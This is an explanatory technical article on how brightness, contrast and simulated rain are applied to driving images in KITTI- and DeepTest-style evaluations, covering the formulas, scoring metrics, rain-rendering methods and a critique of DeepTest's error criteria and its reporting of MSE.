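# How brightness, contrast and rain affect driving-scene neural networks: evidence from KITTI and DeepTest-style evaluations

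## What are KITTI and DeepTest, and which networks do they test?

A driving-scene neural network takes images from a car's camera and computes something a driver would need to know, such as which objects are ahead, which part of the picture is road, or how far to turn the wheel. Its builders train it on images with known answers, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until its outputs come close to those answers. Most of these images show clear roads in daylight. Cars also drive at dusk, under flat grey skies and in rain, where a network that does well on clear footage can do much worse. To measure this drop in performance, researchers take a clean (unaltered) recorded image and make it brighter, darker, lower in contrast or rainy. A change to the pixel values that leaves the geometry of the scene the same is called a photometric shift.

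KITTI is a public set of labelled driving recordings from Germany, and the results based on it mostly concern networks that recognise objects. DeepTest is a tool for testing steering networks, built by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017). It automatically alters recorded driving images and flags steering outputs that stray too far from what they should be. Tian and colleagues did not use KITTI; they used footage of Californian roads from a competition for steering networks organised by Udacity, an online school.

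### KITTI

Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago made KITTI, which is named after the two institutes' initials. They drove a VW station wagon in and around Karlsruhe and recorded six hours of traffic on freeways, country roads and inner-city streets. According to *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, 2013), they recorded on four days at the end of September 2011 and one at the start of October, always in daytime. The car carried two colour and two grayscale cameras, a laser scanner that measures the distance to about 1.3 million points a second, and a satellite positioning system with motion sensors. The team used both kinds of camera because the colour ones resolve less detail and are less sensitive to light. They also cropped the engine hood and the sky region out of the images, so much of what is normally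 the brightest part of an outdoor picture is already missing before any brightness test.

Human annotators marked the objects in the recordings, using eight classes that include cars, vans, trucks, pedestrians, cyclists and trams. KITTI also includes a series of public contests, or benchmarks, based on the recordings, each with its own task and score. The changelog on KITTI's website begins in March 2012 with stereo (distance from a pair of cameras), optical flow (the motion of each pixel between frames) and odometry (the car's own path). Object detection followed the same year, road detection in 2013, 3D object detection in 2017 and semantic segmentation in 2018.

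KITTI's object benchmark is the most relevant to tests of brightness and rain. It has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images, with 80,256 labelled objects in total, according to KITTI's own description, reproduced in CSDN's *The KITTI Vision Benchmark Suite*. Only the training images have public labels, as Voxel51's *KITTI* shows. KITTI's server scores results on the test images, but since 2016 it has accepted at most three submissions a month, far too few to test a dozen alterations at five strengths each. It is more practical to hold back some of the training images and test on those, though different teams may hold back different images.

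KITTI was recorded "mostly under sunny conditions", according to Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*. Geiger and colleagues mention night, tunnels, fog and rain only as conditions they hoped to record later. The mostly sunny images are useful for testing the effect of brightness because a researcher can darken a well-lit image without moving any of the cars in it, so the original labels still hold and any fall in the score comes from the darkening. However, the score on the unaltered images reflects only what one recording car captured in one city over five days of one autumn.

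KITTI does not include steering labels. For each frame, Geiger and colleagues list 30 values from the positioning system, including speed, acceleration and rate of turn, but not steering angle. The curve of the car's path can be calculated from speed and rate of turn. For example, a car turning at 0.1 radians per second while moving at 10 metres per second follows a circle with a radius of 100 metres. This calculation gives the car's path rather than its steering angle.

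A network's own output on clean images can also serve as the reference. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with steering networks on two short KITTI clips, although it studies tiny computed changes to images rather than weather. The comparison measures how far the output moves, but not whether the original output was any good.

### The Udacity footage and Virtual KITTI

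Udacity's footage has what KITTI lacks. Every image carries the steering angle that a human driver applied at that moment, and the task for entrants was to predict the angle from the images alone, as Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, explain. One of the sets that Udacity released consists of two drives along El Camino Real, between its office and San Francisco, on a sunny afternoon and in the evening; the test drives for the challenge used the same road. Zhang and colleagues put the challenge dataset at 101,396 images. The human angle is a reference and not the single correct answer, since a car can safely take a bend in slightly different ways, and Tian and colleagues had to allow for that when they decided what to count as an error. (A warning for anyone who reads further in this literature: there is also a Udacity *simulator*,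 a piece of driving software with artificial roads, and some later papers mean the simulator when they write "Udacity".)

Virtual KITTI is a set of computer-rendered copies of KITTI scenes. Gaidon and colleagues rebuilt five KITTI videos in Unity, a commercial game engine, with the virtual camera and the cars following the recorded paths. They then rendered the same drives in early morning light, before sunset, under overcast skies, in fog and in heavy rain. The engine produces the labels automatically, including pixel-level ones. The first release had about 17,000 frames; *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) used 21,260. A later edition, *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020), has the same five scenes and weather conditions.

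Researchers get the same traffic in the same places, once in sunshine and once in rain, which is next to impossible to film. Gaidon and colleagues found that networks behaved similarly on the real videos and on their plain copies. This is good evidence for the plain copies, but little evidence that rendered rain affects a network as real rain does, because nobody has a real rainy recording of those five drives to compare with the rendered one.

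### Four kinds of network

A *classifier* takes an image and returns one label, such as "pedestrian". A *detector* returns a set of boxes, each with a label and usually a confidence value. A *segmentation network* labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or tree. A *steering network* returns a steering angle.

People often use "classifier" loosely for all four kinds of network. This is partly justified for detectors, which classify the contents of boxes, and segmentation networks, which classify pixels. A steering network outputs a number on a continuous scale, so an output of 3° where the driver chose 4° counts as right or wrong only once somebody sets a tolerance. The claim that "classifiers fail in the rain" could therefore mean wrong labels, missed cars, ragged road edges or wrong steering angles, which are different failures with different scores. KITTI has labels for detectors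 and segmentation networks, but a classifier needs an extra step, such as cropping out the labelled objects and treating each crop as a separate image.

The networks also have different roles in the driving system. The survey *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) contrasts two designs. In the usual one, separate models handle detection, segmentation, tracking and other tasks, and together they make up the driving system. In the other, called end-to-end driving, one self-contained system maps the camera image directly to a driving action such as a steering angle. If darkness makes a detector miss a car, another component may still detect it, for instance from laser scanner data, but an end-to-end steering network has no such backup unless its builders add one.

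Many steering studies reuse DAVE-2, a small end-to-end network from the chip maker NVIDIA. It is a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, describe nine layers: one that normalises the pixel values, five convolutional layers, and three fully connected layers that end in a single number. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. Its output is 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, rather than a steering angle. It uses 1/r because r becomes infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero.

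Whether the normalising layer protects the network against changes in brightness depends on how it normalises. Subtracting each image's own average would cancel a uniform brightening, at least until pixels hit the top of their range, but dividing every pixel by a fixed number would leave a brighter image brighter. Bojarski and colleagues say only that they hard-coded the layer and that training does not change it.

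NVIDIA trained its steering network on about 72 hours of driving, by day and by night, in clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather. Later studies mostly reuse the design but train it on whatever footage they have. Lambertenghi and colleagues, for example, trained theirs in simulators, and describe it as having three convolutional and five fully connected layers, with a throttle output as well as steering. A weakness in such a copy may come from its own design or training images, so it doesn't establish that the network NVIDIA put on the road has the same weakness.

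### The scores

**Intersection over union (IoU)** measures how well a predicted region fits the true one. It is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a car's true box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels. Together they cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 pixels, so the IoU is 4,000/6,000, or about 0.67. The calculation is the same for a segmentation network, but each region consists of all the pixels of one class, such as road, and researchers commonly average the IoU over the classes.

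**Average precision (AP)** is the usual score for detectors, and KITTI ranks detection methods by it. AP depends on the IoU threshold, which sets how much overlap makes a box correct. With a threshold of 0.7, the box in the last example would count as a miss, although most people would say the detector had found the car. To compute AP, we sort the boxes by confidence and go down the list, tracking *precision* (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and *recall* (the share of real objects found so far). Suppose there are four cars and the detector returns four boxes, and the first, second and fourth boxes are correct. Precision is 1/1 when the detector finds the first car, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth car, which contributes zero. The average over the four cars is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, so the AP is about 69%. Benchmarks use the same idea but differ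 in how they sample and smooth the precision-recall curve. Rain could lower the AP by hiding a car altogether or by making the detector more confident in a false box than in a true one.

**Mean squared error (MSE)** is used for steering networks. It is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and reference angles across all images. With errors of 1°, 1°, 1° and 5° on four images, the MSE is (1 + 1 + 1 + 25)/4 = 7. The 5° error contributes 25 of the 28 in the sum, so MSE is suitable if one large steering error is worse than constant small ones.

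An MSE means little without its unit, and papers do not always make the unit easy to find. The MSE of 7 is in square degrees. Tian and colleagues divide the Udacity angles by 25, the car's maximum in degrees, so that they run from −1 to 1. On that scale, the same four errors give an MSE of about 0.011. Zhang and colleagues compute steering error in radians, which would give an MSE of about 0.002.

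### Offline and closed-loop tests

All three scores normally come from an *offline test*, in which the network runs on recorded images and its outputs are compared with the reference. Those outputs don't affect which image comes next. In a *closed-loop test*, the network drives a simulated or real car, so each steering command changes the images it receives next.

Two steering networks that are each off by exactly 1° on every recorded frame have the same offline MSE, even if one alternates between erring left and right and the other always errs left. In a closed loop, the first car would weave a little, while the second would start to drift out of its lane, and its camera would then capture views from positions that no careful human driver had recorded. Because a network trained on human driving alone would slowly drift off the road, Bojarski and colleagues added shifted and rotated images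 to DAVE-2's training data, with the steering label corrected to bring the car back within two seconds.

Recorded footage can also be used for closed-loop testing. Before their road tests, Bojarski and colleagues built a simulator that takes a recorded drive and warps each new frame to show the view from where the network's steering has put the car. When the virtual car is more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counts an intervention and resets the car's position. Their score treats each intervention as six seconds of lost driving, so ten interventions in a 600-second test give 1 − 60/600, or 90% autonomy. This score applies to a whole drive rather than to single frames, and it can't be calculated from the MSE.

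## How are brightness, contrast and rain added to an image?

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. In an ordinary image file, these numbers run from 0 to 255, and higher numbers are brighter. To change the brightness or contrast, a program applies the same calculation to every number. Rain is harder to add because its effects depend on information the file doesn't contain, such as how far away each object is and where water would collect on the road.

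### Brightness and contrast

The usual formula is:

new pixel = clip(α × old pixel + β, 0, 255)

The program multiplies every pixel value by α and then adds β. It clips results above 255 to 255 and results below 0 to 0, because the file can't store values outside that range. Huamán, in a tutorial for the image-processing library OpenCV, calls α the gain and β the bias, and notes that people often treat them as the controls for contrast and brightness. In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues used β from 10 to 100 to change brightness and α from 1.2 to 3.0 to change contrast.

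Adding β = 100 sets every pixel above 155 to 255, and multiplying by α = 3 does the same to every pixel above 85, which can be most of a sunlit scene. This erases the differences between those pixels. For example, a white lane marking at 220 is easy to see on pale concrete at 170, but after adding 100 both are at 255 and the marking disappears. If a steering network goes wrong on this image, the cause may be the missing marking rather than sensitivity to light.

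Multiplying by a gain above 1 also makes the image brighter. Take four pixels with values of 20, 60, 120 and 200, which average 100. Adding 100 gives 120, 160, 220 and 255, which average about 189. Multiplying by 3 gives 60, 180, 255 and 255, which average about 188. The contrast change brightens these pixels about as much as the brightness change does. It also triples the gap between the two darkest pixels and erases the gap between the two brightest. If a network fails on images like this, we can't tell whether the change in contrast or the change in brightness caused the failure.

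Huamán also describes gamma correction, a gentler way to brighten an image. It divides each pixel value by 255, raises the result to a power γ and multiplies by 255 again. With γ = 0.4, a pixel at 20 rises to about 92 and one at 200 only to about 231. Dark areas brighten the most and no values are clipped at 255, so the lane marking would still be visible.

ImageNet-C uses "contrast" in nearly the opposite sense. It is a set of altered photographs for testing classifiers, based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures of everyday things. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 kinds of alteration at five severity levels each. Its definitions matter here because later studies of driving images often reuse them. The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of the code, in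 which the contrast formula is:

new pixel = c × (old pixel − mean) + mean

The mean is the average of that colour over the whole image. For full-sized images, c falls from 0.4 at the mildest level to 0.05 at the most severe. Every pixel moves towards the average, so the image turns flat and grey. The four pixels from before become 68, 84, 108 and 140 at the mildest level and 96, 98, 101 and 105 at the most severe, while their average stays at 100.

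Because c is below 1, every pixel stays within the permitted range and none is clipped. Some detail is still lost to rounding. At c = 0.05, the range from 0 to 255 shrinks to a band about 13 values wide, so many different shades become the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich then saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, which removed a little more detail.

DeepTest's contrast images are therefore harsh and overexposed, while ImageNet-C's look like photographs taken through thick mist. A network could easily cope with one and fail on the other. Contrast has other definitions too. Huamán points out that the contrast tool in GIMP, a photo editor, seems to stretch or squeeze values around the middle of the range, unlike a plain gain. Lambertenghi and colleagues define their contrast change as an increase in luminance differences. The claim that a network is robust to contrast changes means little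 unless we know the formula and whether contrast went up or down.

The meaning of "brightness" also varies, though less. The yamle code converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the three colour numbers. It then adds between 0.1 and 0.5 to the value, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a grey pixel, this has the same effect as adding β. For a dull red pixel of (100, 50, 50), adding 0.1 to the value gives about (126, 63, 63), while adding the equivalent β of 25.5 gives about (126, 76, 76), a paler and greyer red. The difference could matter for brake lights and traffic signals, though probably not for the edge of a road.

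DeepTest's β values and ImageNet-C's brightness levels only make images brighter, so evidence on darkness has to come from studies that subtract from the pixel values or use a gain below 1. Even then, darkening a daytime image doesn't reproduce night, because night images have headlights, street lamps and glare. They also have grainy noise, which can appear in low light and which Hendrycks and Dietterich treat as a separate alteration. If the sky was recorded at 255, darkening only turns it an even grey, because the camera never stored the clouds.

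### Photo-editing overlays and streak filters

Real rain changes a camera image in several ways. Falling drops leave pale streaks because they move while the shutter is open. Distant drops merge into a haze that hides faraway cars more than near ones. Drops on the windscreen or lens bend the light and smear whatever is behind them. The wet road gets darker and shinier and reflects headlights and brake lights, sometimes so strongly that the lane markings are hard to see. The sky is usually darker too.

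Tian and colleagues made their rain in Adobe Photoshop by layering several filters on each image. They list ten strengths for brightness and ten for contrast but none for rain, so another team would find it hard to reproduce. The streaks look like rain at a glance, but later critics pointed out that Tian and colleagues applied a single rain model to all images without taking depth into account. A streak looks the same in front of a nearby truck as in front of a distant hill. Filters of this kind also leave the road surface looking dry.

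Rain overlays can also move. Lambertenghi and colleagues wrote a software library called PerturbationDrive for altering driving images. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) describes a later version that uses video clips of rain filmed against a green screen. The library makes the green pixels transparent and lays the rest of the clip over the camera frames. It keeps the clip in step with the frames, so the rain falls continuously instead of jumping to a new random pattern each time, though it still has no connection to the scene behind it. Continuous motion matters for networks that compare successive frames, as one of those in DeepTest did, because random streaks would register as movement all over the picture.

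Streak filters draw the rain by program instead. A popular one is in imgaug, a Python library for altering training images, which builds its rain effect on its snowflake effect. The snowflake code works in these steps:

1. It scatters random white specks over a small blank image.
2. It thins them out unevenly, so that some areas have more than others.
3. It enlarges the result to the size of the photograph.
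4. It blurs the specks, mostly along the direction of fall, which turns dots into streaks.
5. It blends the streaks into the photograph.

The only inputs are the photograph and some settings, so again there is no depth. Nor are there any drops on the glass.

According to imgaug's documentation, its rain filter stacks one to three layers of streaks and works best on images of around 192 × 256 pixels. On smaller images the drops tend to look like snowflakes unless the user raises the speed setting, and on larger ones the user may need bigger drops. KITTI images are more than 1,200 pixels wide, so a study that runs the filter on them with its default settings may not be testing the effect of rain.

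*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) applied imgaug's rain and fog, at two levels each, to small crops of driving images and noted that the effect is weaker on bright images than on dark ones. This makes sense, because pale streaks barely show against a pale background. The same "heavy rain" setting is therefore a milder test for a car in the sun than for a car in the shade.

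Some filters combine several changes. fastai's *RandomRain* draws slanted light-grey lines, by default 20 pixels long and one pixel wide. It also blurs the image and lowers its brightness with a coefficient of 0.7, on the grounds that rainy scenes are blurry and rainy days are usually shady. Combining these changes is sensible for producing a plausible picture, but it causes a problem in experiments. If a detector misses more cars, the cause could be the lines, the blur or the darkness. To find out, a researcher would have to apply the blur and the darkening without the lines and compare the results.

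### Rendering rain with depth and physics

If a program has the distance to each point in the scene, it can place rain between the camera and the objects. Volk, Müller and colleagues did this for KITTI's paired-camera images in *Towards Robust CNN-based Object Detection through Augmentation with Synthetic Rain Variations*. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the left and right images. They used this difference to estimate the scene's depth and rebuild it in three dimensions. They then added rain streaks to the empty space, following physical rules, and rendered the result from the camera's position. A drop near the lens makes a long, thick streak, while one 20 metres away makes a tiny streak that a car 10 metres away can hide.

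They set rain in physical units, with a rate from 0 to 80 mm per hour and an angle of fall from −30° to 30°. They give 40 mm per hour as an hourly extreme that Europe has already seen, so their maximum is twice that. Brightness is set separately, from 25% to 200% of the original, so the effect of the rain streaks can be distinguished from the effect of darkening if the scores are also published separately.

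Volk and colleagues also added drops to a virtual windscreen, placed 10 cm in front of the camera at an angle of 63°. It carries between 1,000 and 2,000 drops, only some of which are in view. The number doesn't depend on the rain rate, because in a real car it depends on how often the wipers pass. The drops' average radius grows from 0.3 mm to 0.8 mm as the rain gets heavier. A real drop acts as a small lens that shows a distorted picture of the scene. To reproduce this, they used ray tracing, which follows light paths through each drop to work out what the camera would see.

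Unlike most makers of artificial rain, they also compared theirs with real rain. They filmed a scene rich in edges and corners in rain that averaged 52 mm per hour, then filmed it again as soon as the rain stopped. They added simulated rain to the dry-weather frames at several rates. Then they ran the Harris corner detector, a classic algorithm, and counted how many of the 20 best corners matched correctly with a separate clean image, averaged over seven frames.

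| Images | Correct matches out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No rain | 16.27 |
| Real rain, 52 mm per hour | 15.71 |
| Simulated, 40 mm per hour | 15.57 |
| Simulated, 70 mm per hour | 13.86 |
| Simulated, 100 mm per hour | 13.14 |

Volk and colleagues concluded that the simulation has similar effects to real rain, and they report that two other sets of images agreed. However, the simulated rain may be slightly too harsh for its stated intensity. Interpolating between the results for 40 and 70 mm per hour gives a score of about 14.9 for simulated rain at 52 mm per hour. That is a fall of 1.4 matches, compared with about 0.6 for the real rain. Seven frames are few, though, and the real rain may have been lighter than average at the moment of filming. The comparison also covers only falling rain. They filmed the "no rain" images immediately after the shower, when the ground was presumably still wet,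 so the effect of a wet surface cancelled out. Their method doesn't add a wet surface to the KITTI images either, so those images show heavy rain over a dry road.

Another project, by the research group astra-vision, combines a simulator of falling particles with a database of how rain streaks look under different lighting. This makes the streaks themselves look more realistic, which is useful because a streak in front of a headlight is far brighter than one in front of a hedge.

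In closed-loop tests, PerturbationDrive has to keep up with a simulator running at 30 frames per second, so Leonhard and colleagues simulate drops on the lens with a method that takes less computing time than ray tracing. Each drop is a particle with a position, a size and a speed, and the program updates all three with a little randomness for every frame. The drops slide down, drift sideways and sometimes merge. They look like semi-transparent streaks and don't bend the light, but they stay on the glass from one frame to the next, so they can hide the same part of the road for a while.

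The program can also use a method called GradCAM to find the parts of the image that matter most to the network, then place the drops there. This makes the test harsher, but the results no longer show how ordinary rain affects the network, because real drops don't fall mainly on those parts.

### Learned weather, simulators and diffusion models

Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, learn weather changes from examples because nobody has a formula for turning a dry street into a wet one. The usual tool is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks improve by competing. One network, the generator, alters images, and the other learns to tell the altered images from real photographs. Given a set of sunny images and a set of rainy ones, the generator can learn to translate from one to the other. The main advantage is that the two sets don't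 have to show the same places, since matching sunny and rainy images hardly exist.

DeepRoad, a 2018 tool for testing steering networks, brought this approach to DeepTest-style evaluation by using GAN-based translation to turn sunny driving images into snowy and rainy ones. In principle, the translation captures everything that rainy photographs have in common, such as grey skies, dull colours, shiny roads and haze, without anyone having to list these effects in advance.

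A generator gives the tester less control than a streak filter, which leaves the road where it was. The generator learns only to produce images that pass for rainy ones, so it may bend a kerb, remove a faint lane marking or put a smear where a cyclist was. The recorded steering angle or the object labels may then be wrong for the new image, and the test would count a correct answer as an error. The tester also can't set a rain rate in millimetres.

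The generator's training images also matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded CycleGAN, a widely used translation method, from their tests because it needs input images that match its training set, which makes it unsuitable for driving scenes in general. They also excluded style transfer, which applies the look of one picture to another, because it exaggerated textures and shifted colours unrealistically. Robey and colleagues report good results with weather effects learned from images, but mostly on small, simple pictures such as single traffic signs and house numbers, where the generator has far fewer chances to make a mistake than in a whole street scene.

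Simulated weather, such as the rain in Virtual KITTI, avoids the problem of wrong labels. A simulator can add streaks, fog, a dark sky and a wet road, and some, such as CARLA, have separate settings for falling rain and for water lying on the road. But the quality of the result is limited by the materials and effects built for that simulator, and Leonhard and colleagues note that realistic bad weather often requires custom ones. A simulated street differs from a real one even in sunshine, so to isolate the effect of rain, we have to compare simulated rain with simulated sun rather than with KITTI's real images.

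The most recent option is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To change the weather, a program can start from a partly noised copy of the clean image and guide the steps with a text prompt such as "the same road in heavy rain". Because these models are trained on huge numbers of photographs, they can add puddles, spray and reflected tail lights, which streak filters can't. Like GANs, they can also move or invent objects. Adding less noise at the start keeps the scene closer to the original but limits how much rain the model can add. Some programs also give the model a depth map or a segmentation map to preserve the layout, which works better for cars and kerbs than for thin things like lane markings. If the model processes each frame separately, the puddles may change shape between frames.

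More realistic images don't always make a better experiment. A filter that draws rain streaks over a photo is crude, but it keeps the labels valid and changes one thing at a time. A diffusion model may produce a convincing rainy street, but it can also change the direction of the road, so someone has to check thousands of images for such changes.

### How researchers choose the severity levels

Most studies apply each alteration at several strengths and number them, often from 1 to 5. The numbers have no common unit, except where a study uses a physical measure such as rain rate.

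For PerturbationDrive, Lambertenghi and colleagues first collected the image alterations that other researchers had used. They found 2,943 papers, ranked them by citations and date, and read down the list until ten papers in a row added nothing new. Their catalogue has 38 types of alteration from 20 sources, in eight groups: noise, blur, weather, distortion, geometric changes such as rotation, graphic patterns, colour changes and generative methods. They dropped the types that could make a driving image invalid, for instance by turning the road upside down, which left 32.

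The weather group consists of frosted glass, snow, fog, brightness and contrast. Rain is not among the 38 types, although DeepTest was one of the sources. It appears in PerturbationDrive only in the later version, with the moving overlays and lens drops. ImageNet-C has no rain among its 15 types either. The closest effect in the yamle code is an extra one called spatter, which adds pale turquoise water at levels 1 to 3 and brown mud at levels 4 and 5. A good "weather" score in a study that uses either set may therefore not measure performance in rain.

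To set the levels, Lambertenghi and colleagues strengthened each alteration until they could no longer understand the scene. The strength just below that point became level 5, and they divided the range up to it into five equal steps. Leonhard and colleagues give more detail. Three people judged the images independently, then agreed on a limit based on whether a person could still confidently choose a suitable driving action. This is a reasonable ceiling because an image that a person can still drive from contains the necessary information, so missing information can't explain a network's failure.

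However, equal increases in a setting do not produce equal increases in difficulty. If the limit for added brightness were β = 200, the levels would be 40, 80, 120, 160 and 200. At level 1, pixel values from 0 to 215 would not be clipped, but by level 5 that range would shrink to 0 to 55. Most of the clipping in a bright image might therefore occur by level 2, while a dark image would have hardly any until the last levels.

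For the moving overlays, Leonhard and colleagues vary the opacity instead, raising it in equal steps from 20% at level 1 to 100% at level 5. This changes how faint the rain looks but not how much there is, so level 1 shows a faint downpour rather than a drizzle.

ImageNet-C has a fixed list of settings for each alteration, and the list depends on the size of the image. In the yamle code, a contrast setting of c = 0.4 is level 1 for a full-sized photograph and level 3 for one that is 32 pixels wide. The same level can therefore refer to different settings even within one benchmark, so comparing scores across studies requires the actual settings as well as the level numbers.

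## What did DeepTest measure, and what did it find?

DeepTest grew out of an earlier tool, DeepXplore, and Kexin Pei and Suman Jana worked on both. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave the same image to several networks that do the same job and treated any disagreement as a sign that at least one was wrong, so nobody had to label the image by hand. For driving, they trained three variants of DAVE-2 on Udacity footage. DeepXplore brightened or darkened an ordinary frame in small steps, changing every pixel by the same amount. At each step it calculated whether brightening or darkening would push the networks' outputs further apart while activating more neurons, the computing units in a network. Starting from 2,000 frames for each network, it found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 altered frames that made the networks disagree. In one example, a network correctly steered left on the original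 image but steered right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

These totals are high because DeepXplore is designed to search for disagreement. On most frames, some change in brightness can make the networks disagree, but the totals don't measure how often an ordinary change in light would do so. The method also misses any mistake that all the networks make. DeepTest needs only one network and a rule for what its output should be.

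### The three networks and their images

Tian and colleagues tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which placed second, third and sixth in Udacity's steering challenge. They chose these networks because all three use Keras, the software framework that DeepTest supported. The networks process their images differently, so a change in brightness can affect each one differently.

Epoch is a single convolutional network that processes one frame at a time. Its trained weights weren't public, so Tian and colleagues trained a copy from the Epoch team's instructions. According to Oinar and Kim's *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022), the team included random brightness changes in its training, but Tian and colleagues don't say whether they did the same.

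Chauffeur uses a convolutional network to extract features from each frame and a second network, with a form of memory, to combine the features of the last 100 frames. In the published code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, Chauffeur first equalises each frame, spreading its brightness values evenly over the whole range. The equalised frame depends only on how its pixels rank in brightness, so adding the same β to every pixel should change almost nothing until some pixels reach 255 and clip.

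Rambo merges the outputs of three convolutional networks. Its input is the differences among three consecutive grayscale frames. Adding the same brightness offset β to every frame therefore leaves the input unchanged unless pixels clip, but a contrast gain of α = 2 doubles the differences.

On this reasoning, Epoch should have the most trouble with brightness, since it has neither protection.

Tian and colleagues varied brightness (β from 10 to 100) and contrast (α from 1.2 to 3.0) using the settings described earlier, none of which darkens an image or reduces its contrast. They also shifted, scaled, sheared, rotated and blurred the images. Applying these seven kinds of change at ten settings each to 1,000 frames produced 70,000 altered images. They added rain and fog separately, using the Photoshop overlays.

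Tian and colleagues describe the 1,000 frames as a random selection, but the code for Chauffeur uses consecutive frames from one drive, presumably because the network also needs the preceding 100 frames. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues give the frame rate of the Udacity footage as 20 per second in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), so 1,000 frames cover only 50 seconds of driving.

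### The search for neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage, the fraction of a network's neurons that at least one test image activates, to measure how much of the network a set of tests has exercised. Tian and colleagues count a neuron as activated when its output, scaled relative to the other outputs in its layer, exceeds 0.2. A neuron in a convolutional layer produces a grid of outputs, so they average the grid first.

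Neuron coverage adapts an idea from software testing, where programmers check how many lines of a program their tests have run. Tian and colleagues assume that a network treats images with similar neuron coverage in similar ways, so an image that activates new neurons should reveal new behaviour.

DeepTest looks for such images with a greedy search, which accepts any improvement at once and never reconsiders it:

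1. Take one of the original frames.
2. Choose two kinds of change and a random strength for each, giving priority to kinds that have raised coverage before.
3. Apply them and check whether the new image activates any neuron that no earlier image has activated.
4. If it does, keep the new image and continue from there, so that changes accumulate.
5. After a fixed number of failures (ten in the code), go back to an earlier image.

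Starting from 100 frames, the search raised coverage from 46% to 88% in Chauffeur's convolutional part and from 25% to 51% in Epoch. In Rambo's three parts, it rose from 44% to 64%, 30% to 70% and 97% to 98%.

The published code differs from this description. For Chauffeur, it uses activation thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, not 0.2. Its search also draws β from −21 to 20 and α from 0.1 to 1.9, so unlike the fixed settings it sometimes darkens an image or reduces its contrast. When the Chauffeur script applies two changes in a row, it applies the second to the unaltered image, so the first is lost. The script puts the kind of change it has prioritised first, so the prioritised change is the one lost. Changes still accumulate from one accepted image to the next, but if this script produced the published figures, the search was more random than the description suggests.

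### When does a steering output count as an error?

Nobody can write down the correct steering angle for every possible image. Software testers have the same problem with many programs. One solution is to use a metamorphic relation, which is a rule about how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 37° but does know that it equals the sine of 143°, so a program that gives different values for the two has a bug.

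For driving, the obvious relation is that a change of light or weather shouldn't change the steering angle. Tian and colleagues considered requiring identical outputs but decided that this would flag too many harmless differences. They used this rule instead:

(label − output on altered image)² ≤ λ × MSE on original images

The label is the human driver's steering angle, and the tester chooses λ. Each altered image that breaks the rule counts as one violation, which DeepTest calls an "erroneous behaviour".

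The results by network use λ = 5. Tian and colleagues report an MSE of 0.06 for Chauffeur on the original images, so the squared error may be up to 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. Taking the square root (about 0.548) and multiplying by the car's maximum steering angle of 25° gives about 13.7°, which is a large tolerance relative to that maximum.

The tolerance also differs between networks. The same calculation gives 12.5° for Rambo, with an MSE of 0.05, and 17.7° for Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10. The least accurate network gets the widest tolerance, which makes it look better when we compare counts.

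The rule isn't quite a metamorphic relation either, because it compares the network's output with the human's angle rather than with its output on the original frame. If Chauffeur were 15° off on a clean frame and still 15° off after brightening, that would count as a violation even though brightening had no effect. Such cases can't explain most of the results, though. The images that broke the rule had an MSE of 0.41, compared with 0.035 for their originals, so on average the alteration made a large difference.

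Tian and colleagues added a filter for the simple changes. They counted violations only for settings that satisfied:

|MSE on altered images − MSE on original images| ≤ ε

DeepTest used this filter because some changes alter the correct steering angle. After a 30° rotation, the human driver's angle may no longer be correct, and a large rise in average error is a sign of this. The filter makes less sense for brightness, because the driver's angle stays correct as long as the road is visible, so a large rise in error is what the test should find.

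With ε = 0.03, the filter would exclude a brightness setting that raised Chauffeur's average error from 0.06 to 0.10, along with all its violations. The brightness and contrast counts therefore come only from settings that had little effect on average error. A count of zero could mean that the network handled every setting well or that it did too badly for any setting to pass the filter. DeepTest didn't apply the filter to rain or fog.

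### Is the "MSE" really a mean squared error?

The 0.06 that Tian and colleagues list as the "reported MSE" of both Rambo and Chauffeur is probably a root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE. Udacity scored its challenge by RMSE. Oinar and Kim give Rambo's RMSE as 0.056, and Ul Haq and colleagues give Chauffeur's as 0.058, both of which round to 0.06. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), a follow-up by Ul Haq's group, also treats Udacity's scores as RMSE.

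Tian and colleagues' own measurements seem to have the same problem. The published script for checking Rambo's accuracy uses a function called "calc_rmse" to take the square root of the average squared error, but prints the result with the label "mse".

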